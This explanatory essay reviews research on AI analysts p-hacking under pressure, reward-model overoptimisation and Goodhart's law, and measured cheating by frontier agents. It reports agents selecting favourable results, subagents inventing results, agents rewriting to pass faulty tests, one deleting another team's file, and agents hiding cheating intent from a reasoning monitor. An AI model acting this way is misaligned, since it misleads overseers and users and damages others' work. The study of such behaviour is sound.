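This experiment shows how easily a person with a preferred conclusion could get a respectable-looking analysis to support it. It doesn't show that the agents seek significance when left alone, because nothing in it rewarded them for a result. Fa and Culjak (2026) demonstrated the same problem on a smaller scale in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. They asked one agent to find a link between vitamin D and depression and another to find none in the same data. The first reported a significant association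 (p = 0.0006) and the second no evidence of one (p = 0.855). These results conflict less than they appear to. The first agent's estimate lies within the second's confidence interval, so the second agent had mainly found a less precise analysis.

### AI analysts told which result to prefer

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question to two agents, Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. They ran each agent 20 times under three sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one stated a belief that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies, and one told the agent to select the results closest to that hypothesis.

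| Instructions | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Alizadeh and colleagues found that the stated belief had little effect on conclusions and left the average estimate almost unchanged, which seems to contradict Miao and colleagues. But they averaged all the models an agent ran, which would largely hide selection at the last step, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one the agent chose to report after 100 attempts. Miao and colleagues also compared two opposing beliefs with each other and used a different model.

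Telling Claude Code to select supporting results changed its conclusions far more than its estimates. The share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 19% to 26%. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in conclusions mainly to missing decision rules. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans stated in advance what would count as support, such as a significant negative result for at least four of six outcomes. Under the instruction to select, only eight of 20 did. But 18 of those 20 runs supported the hypothesis, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have done so. A rule written by the agent therefore gave little protection.

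Pressure to confirm a result can also make agents overlook missing evidence. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex could reproduce published results, and included tasks where the right answer was that the data or code was unavailable. Prompts that pushed for the published finding reduced accuracy on these tasks from 100% to 70% for Claude Code and from 90% to 60% for Codex. Accuracy across all tasks did not fall, so the overall score alone would not have shown this drop.

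The clearest sign of p-hacking comes from *Inference after coding agents* (2026), in which agents repeatedly analysed employment data. Their reported p-values bunched just below 0.05, much as exam scores in New York bunched at the pass mark. Agents chose a given way of measuring employment, or of adjusting for differences between chains, 2 to 12.6 times as often when it gave the most significant result. AI reviewers judged up to 99.5% of the analyses sound. However, the paper reports that Claude explicitly refused to pick the most compelling finding, and concludes that selective behaviour depends on both the model and the context.

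### Two projects without significant reward hacking

Agents with a strong reason to produce an impressive result do not always p-hack. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

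Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant reward hacking, the usual term for gaming by an AI system. The agents began with claims that would have been easy to promote, but dropped them when the evidence went the other way. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in an honest negative result.

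This is encouraging, but Kirgis and colleagues count only hiding or misrepresenting experiments and data as reward hacking. Both agents gave up their best ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as substantial findings, which some of the collaborators considered similar to reward hacking. Subagents, to which the main agents delegated work, also invented or misreported results five times. The main agents caught all five, but they had been told to double-check that work. Two projects and one repeat are too few to detect a behaviour that occurs in, say, one project in ten.

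### Comparing a result with the analyses not reported

Since reviewers rarely catch selection in a final report, Miao and colleagues propose checking how unusual the reported result is. They have agents with various beliefs run thousands of analyses of the same data, discard the analyses with major errors, and compare the reported result with the rest. The result's *m-value* is twice the share of the remaining analyses whose results are at least as extreme in the same direction. A result with an m-value below 0.05 is in the most extreme 5%.

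They applied this to the human teams' results on immigration, using 4,392 analyses that cost about $100. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% of their results would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among the teams' statistically significant results it was 40%. Among the agents' own significant results it was 16.7%.

The excess suggests that human researchers had selected their results, but a low m-value doesn't prove selection in any single case, because the best analysis may be one that few agents think of. The m-value also depends on which agents and beliefs are included in the comparison, though rebuilding the comparison with Codex changed few of the classifications. If a journal required a high m-value, researchers would have a reason to choose conventional analyses, including those that repeat common mistakes.

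### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

*Preregistration* means publishing the plan of a study before collecting the data. Like sample splitting, it works because the data used to get the result played no part in the choice of analysis. This protection disappears when researchers use a language model to label existing material, such as reviews or food diaries, because they can try many prompts, keep the one that gives the desired answer and then preregister it.

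Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest that researchers commit in advance to running a study on a model that has not been released yet. The researcher chooses the prompts and settings using current models, publishes them along with a list of which kinds of future model would qualify, and runs the study on the first qualifying model released. This could reduce p-hacking because a prompt tuned to exploit one model's quirks may not work on the next.

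Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, all of which the researchers assumed were written by humans. In the other, models compared two days of a person's food diary and picked the one with fewer calories, which should be the second day about half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or to pick the second day at least 53% of the time.

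The next model failed to reproduce 17 of 23 hacks on the reviews and 32 of 44 on the diaries, about 73% overall. In Thomas and colleagues' own preregistered experiment, the first qualifying model blocked 6 of 7 hacks. If a researcher picked the most promising combination instead of a random one, the method still blocked at least 60%. Real effects added to the diary data were about as easy to detect on the next model as on the same one. The average wait for a new model was 14.5 days.

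The diary result is weaker than it looks. Each model judged only 100 pairs of days, so a model guessing at random would score at least 53% about 31% of the time. If the hacks were just lucky guesses, they would fail on the next model about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. A score on 100 pairs must reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two did. The reviews are better evidence, because any AI label there is an error by the model, but there are only 23 cases.

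A researcher could also preregister several versions and mention only the one that worked. If each version independently had a 27% chance of carrying over, at least one of five would succeed 79% of the time. To detect this, readers would need to see every plan the researcher had filed. The method also protects only the part of a study that the language model performs. If an agent has p-hacked a regression on an old dataset, the same code will give the same result whichever model runs it.

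### Counting offenders caught

A count of discoveries can mislead even when every discovery is true, and this applies to ticket inspectors catching fare evaders. *Visible or Covert?* (Wallimann, Brütsch and Huber, 2026) analyzes 178,686 ticket inspections in 2025 on the buses of PostAuto, Switzerland's largest regional bus operator. After adjusting for differences between bus lines and times of day, the paper estimates that inspectors in uniform caught 0.156 fewer fare evaders per hour than those in plain clothes, a difference of about 26% of the average of 0.6.

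They also used the data to find the rule that would catch the most evaders per hour. Under that rule, inspectors would wear plain clothes in 91.8% of the situations studied. At PostAuto's usual fines, plain clothes would bring in about 14 to 16 more francs per hour of inspection.

But uniformed inspectors may catch fewer people because passengers see them coming and buy a ticket. Wallimann and colleagues found no significant difference in how many passengers the two groups checked per hour, which fits this explanation. The bus company benefits when a passenger pays on seeing a uniform, but the inspector records one fewer detection. Passengers who often see uniforms may also pay on later trips, though the researchers did not measure this effect.

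A count of detections could favour the worse policy. Suppose a line has 10,000 trips a day, a fare of 4 francs and a fine of 100 francs. Inspectors check 200 passengers at random and catch every one of them who has no ticket.

| | Plain clothes | Uniforms |
|---|---|---|
| Trips without a ticket | 600 | 400 |
| Evaders caught | 12 | 8 |
| Fines | 1,200 francs | 800 francs |
| Lost fares | 2,400 francs | 1,600 francs |

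Plainclothes inspectors catch 50% more fare evaders than uniformed ones and collect 400 francs more in fines, but the company loses 800 francs more in fares. If it paid inspectors for each evader caught, they would choose plain clothes.

The real effect on evasion could be the opposite. Passengers can avoid inspectors they recognise, and covert checks might discourage people from travelling without a ticket on any bus. To find out, the company could randomly assign each line either uniformed or plain-clothes inspectors for several months. It could then estimate the share of passengers without tickets using separate covert checks on every line that don't count towards any inspector's pay.

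## Optimising an AI system against a proxy

Training an AI system on a score makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If some behaviour raises the score without raising what the score stands for, training can produce and reinforce it without any plan to deceive. The system doesn't have to work out that the behaviour scores well, whereas an inspector paid for each fare evader caught has to work out that wearing plain clothes earns more.

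Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly. The reward model's score is a proxy for the target, which is the quality of the answers as people would judge it.

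Greater capability can also make gaming easier. A coding agent that can edit files may rewrite a failing test in seconds, while a weaker one can only attempt the task. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating on tests of AI agents may become a larger threat if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat.

### True quality that rises and then falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models from the GPT-3 series. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced the human judges and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the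 proxy and the gold model.

They optimised against the proxy by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by the *KL divergence* between the new and original distributions of answers, which is zero if the two are the same and grows as they move apart. For best-of-n sampling, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 when n is 1,000.

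The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, the gain in the gold score was close to

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

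Selection on noise cannot explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the basic model's formula would apply, and the gold score would keep rising by a fraction k of each increase in the proxy. The proxy's errors must therefore change in some way at high scores.

A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This counts against the idea that greater capability always makes gaming worse, but the comparison covers only two sizes, both small by current standards, and both models could only write text.

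Later work found the same curve in other settings. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for true quality. Correcting for answer length, an obvious feature to exploit, did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

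Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality across answers, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, departing further from the starting model cannot raise this ceiling. More data raises it very slowly. Doubling the ceiling means multiplying the logarithm by four, which takes roughly a trillion comparisons if one starts from a thousand.

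They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, and log M explained 99.0%. The test therefore hardly distinguishes the two, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. The theory sets an upper limit on what any method could gain from the data, so it explains why quality stops rising but doesn't predict the fall that Gao and colleagues saw.

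### Why the tails of the error matter

Heavy optimisation against a proxy can merely stop helping, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the weak Goodhart's law, or it can do harm, which they call the strong Goodhart's law. Which of these happens depends on how often the proxy makes enormous errors.

Suppose again that the proxy equals the target plus an independent error. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and otherwise light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, choosing answers with ever higher proxy scores raises their average quality without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the target's tail is sufficiently lighter, average quality eventually returns to where it started, and any gain from moderate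 selection is lost, because an extremely high score almost always results from a huge error.

Heavy tails also defeat the usual safeguard, which is to penalise divergence from the starting model. Suppose an error larger than t has probability 1/t² under the starting model. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million answers. If training makes them occur once in 1,000 answers, the average score rises by about 20, yet the divergence is only about 0.01. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a divergence of at least 200. With heavy tails, a model can therefore score highly despite a strict penalty by behaving normally almost all the time and exploiting the reward model only rarely.

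Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 but would raise its average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring for the two models, though both are small and old. A bounded reward would rule out heavy tails.

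A light-tailed error guarantees a good result only if it is independent of the target, and Kwa and colleagues think that real reward models violate this condition. Suppose a reward model scores an answer by its length ℓ in pages, while its true quality is ℓ − ℓ²/4. Quality peaks at two pages, then falls to zero at four and −3 at six. Optimisation does harm here even if no answer can exceed six pages, because beyond two pages extra length raises the score but lowers the quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* proves that without independence even a light-tailed error can do harm, and that a lighter tail can make the harm worse.

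### Effort spread over measured and unmeasured qualities

Economists' standard model of a similar problem is the multitask model of Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991). A worker has several tasks, the employer can measure only some of them, and stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest. The quick, useless interviews at Campbell's employment office are an example.

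Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. An agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide between several qualities of its work, such as accuracy, clarity and safety. Effort e_i produces an amount g_i(e_i) of quality i, with diminishing returns, and quality i is worth w_i to the designer. The agent behaves as if each unit of quality i were worth

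λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation measures it, and (1 − λ)w_i if it doesn't.

Here r_i is the weight of quality i in the evaluation, and λ is the extent to which the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. If λ is above zero, unmeasured qualities get too little effort. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is an equilibrium that patches to the reward model cannot remove.

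The size of the loss is a separate question. In one example, two qualities are equally valuable but only one is measured. Both w and r equal 1, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it.

| λ | Effort on the measured quality | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Loss of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |

With λ at 0.5, the distortion is large but reduces the value to the designer by only 5%. Doubling the agent's total effort would raise that value by 41%, so a more capable agent could be well worth having despite the distortion. The theorem compares the agent with an ideal one, and doesn't show that training on an incomplete measure is worse than not training at all.

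The "distortion index" for each quality is the agent's weight on it divided by the designer's weight. If human raters reward pleasing answers twice as much as the designer would, and λ is 0.5, the index for pleasantness is 1.5, which predicts flattery. Wang and Huang note that developers can estimate r_i from the reward model before releasing a system, which an employer usually can't do for a human worker. Someone must still list the qualities and decide how much each is worth.

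They also argue that tools make the problem worse. Each tool adds a quality to check, and each pair of tools may add another, because the agent can combine them badly. If every pair adds one, 10 tools bring 55 qualities and 20 tools bring 210. An evaluator who can run five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 48% with 20. These percentages treat all qualities as equally important, though, and many pairs of tools may hardly matter.

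Wang and Huang intend their axioms to be ones that no alignment researcher could deny, but the step from "finite evaluation" to unmeasured qualities is open to doubt. A score covers a quality if it falls when that quality gets worse, so a single score can cover many qualities, contrary to their claim that it covers only one dimension however complex the evaluator is. A score equal to the designer's total value would give the agent exactly the right incentives. The model also assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for another. Wang and Huang accept that overlap weakens the distortion, and the overlap can be large, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, where studying raises both marks at once.

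They conjecture that, above some level of capability, an agent would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that further gains in capability could then leave the designer worse off.

### Strong optimisation of a thin specification

In Wang and Huang's model, an agent neglects what nobody measures. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents capable enough to do much more harm. Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for limiting outages and passing simulation tests. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get a change accepted. A very capable one could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass, which would risk a disastrous blackout.

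In the model, the designer fixes a proxy reward in advance, the reward depends only on outcomes, and the agent knows enough about the world to choose the best plan for the proxy. Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain if the average result is to reach a safety threshold V. Their answer is at least

D(V, v) / a bits.

Here v is roughly the value of the result when a capable agent pursues an arbitrary goal. D(V, v) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. The last term, a, is the highest chance that a capable agent could have of bringing about any one particular outcome if it tried. A small a raises the requirement because the designer has to say which other outcomes would be acceptable when the agent can't achieve the first choice.

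If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the proxy needs about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is a small dataset. Marklund and colleagues reach prohibitively large figures by supposing that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might have to specify millions or billions of them.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether the next will be. Reward models, however, are useful because they generalise from one case to similar ones. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, and *a* becomes the chance of reaching a whole group. If one group were as broad as "the grid runs normally" and an agent could reach it half the time, the requirement would drop to about 5 bits. Marklund and colleagues argue that *a* would stay tiny,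 because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The danger is therefore greatest where good outcomes are rare and have little in common, and the main dispute is whether the real world is like that.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that a single error in an agent's values can lead to catastrophe. In their example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible combinations. People value three of these at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. If the agent shares these values except that it values the collision at 1, strong optimisation leads to the collision. Most single errors would be harmless. For example, an agent whose only error was to value the third combination at 0.3 would still choose the best one. The proof shows that a test allowing one error can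 let a catastrophic agent through, but it does not give the probability that training would produce one.

Limited optimisation can do better. Marklund and colleagues prove Goldilocks' Law, as they call it, which states that however few bits of information the designer can supply, some proxy and some level of optimisation beat the best result available without any information, provided that the policies that look equally good in advance sometimes turn out not to be. This is also an existence proof, so a designer can't use it to judge whether a particular proxy is good enough or how far to optimise it.

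### Limits on optimisation

The conservative rule for AI systems is to limit how strongly they are optimised against the proxy. Like reducing the weight on a gameable credit score, this gives up some of the proxy's potential benefit to avoid the range where the proxy is misleading. Developers usually apply the limit by training the model to maximise its average proxy score minus a multiple of its divergence from a trusted starting model.

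This penalty appears to work mainly by making training stop sooner. Gao and colleagues compared runs with different penalties and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence a model had reached. At any given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

The important choice is therefore where to stop optimising. Gao and colleagues' two formulas imply the following gains in true quality, as a share of the peak gain.

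| Divergence, relative to the best level | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| The best level | 100% | 100% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| Nine times | −300% | −30% |

Stopping far short of the peak loses a quarter of the gain or less, while going far past it can erase the gain and leave the system worse than it was before optimisation. The last row extrapolates a long way, but the asymmetry favours stopping early when a developer is unsure where the peak lies. Users then get a less useful system than the proxy could have supported.

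The formula of Aouad and colleagues implies that the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so the optimisation of general-purpose AI needs a principled limit. They add that limited data, computing power and model size keep a trained model from fully satisfying even a perfect objective, which creates a second gap between intended and actual behaviour.

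A developer could detect when further optimisation stops improving quality by collecting fresh human judgements that play no part in training, just as a second group of users gives a reliable measure of a new feature. This works well for flattery or padded prose, where the developer can go back to an earlier version, but it doesn't address the irreversible loss of control that worries Maier and colleagues. However, their claim that harmful over-optimisation is plausibly the default rests largely on nobody having shown that the gap between the proxy and the true goal is of a harmless kind. That is a reason for caution more than evidence of how likely the harm is.

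Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimisation directly, such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction q of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If one option in 1,000 is a disaster with the highest proxy score, a maximiser always chooses it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% chooses it 1% of the time. In general, a quantilizer makes any bad outcome at most 1/q times as likely as under a random choice. The protection depends on the set of options the quantilizer starts from. In the railway example, picking from the top half gives an average value of 0.45, slightly worse than the 0.5 from setting the switches at random.

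### How often AI agents cheat

Reward hacking is common enough to measure directly. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1%.

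*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports the largest experiments on how cheating spreads. The 17 preregistered experiments involved 20,111 agents. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating. In some experiments, the agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected.

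| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, record still empty | 33% |
| In a team, record shows only honest work | 4% |
| In a team, record shows an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record shows a cheat, nearly always rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Vaid traced the 33% to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated, while 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included it.

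The comparison between 94% and 4% comes from live teams, so it may partly reflect problems on which cheating was easier. Experiments with planted cheats don't have this weakness. When Vaid added one accepted cheat to the record, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% without it. The same change raised gpt-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

Agents could take an accepted cheat as permission or just as a working method to copy, and both seem to matter. Adding a line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the acceptance had some effect, but most agents still copied. Showing lone agents a working cheat without attributing it to anyone raised cheating only from 4 to 12 out of 60.

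In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. The share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. Cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. It did carry over in a separate experiment, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty.

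These agents ran on released models with fixed weights, so cheating spread without further training on the faulty tests. The same model could look honest or dishonest depending on what it had just read, so testing one agent alone is a poor guide to how a team will behave. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setting. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and the experimenter planted the first cheat in most experiments.

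Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

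Cheating here includes both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to get a job done, as when an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. An average over scenarios can hide a concentrated weakness, since an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This matters because a published cheating rate is itself a proxy, and training against a measure of cheating can hide it instead of ending it. Vaid cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the monitor's verdict was added to the training reward, strongly optimised agents kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning.
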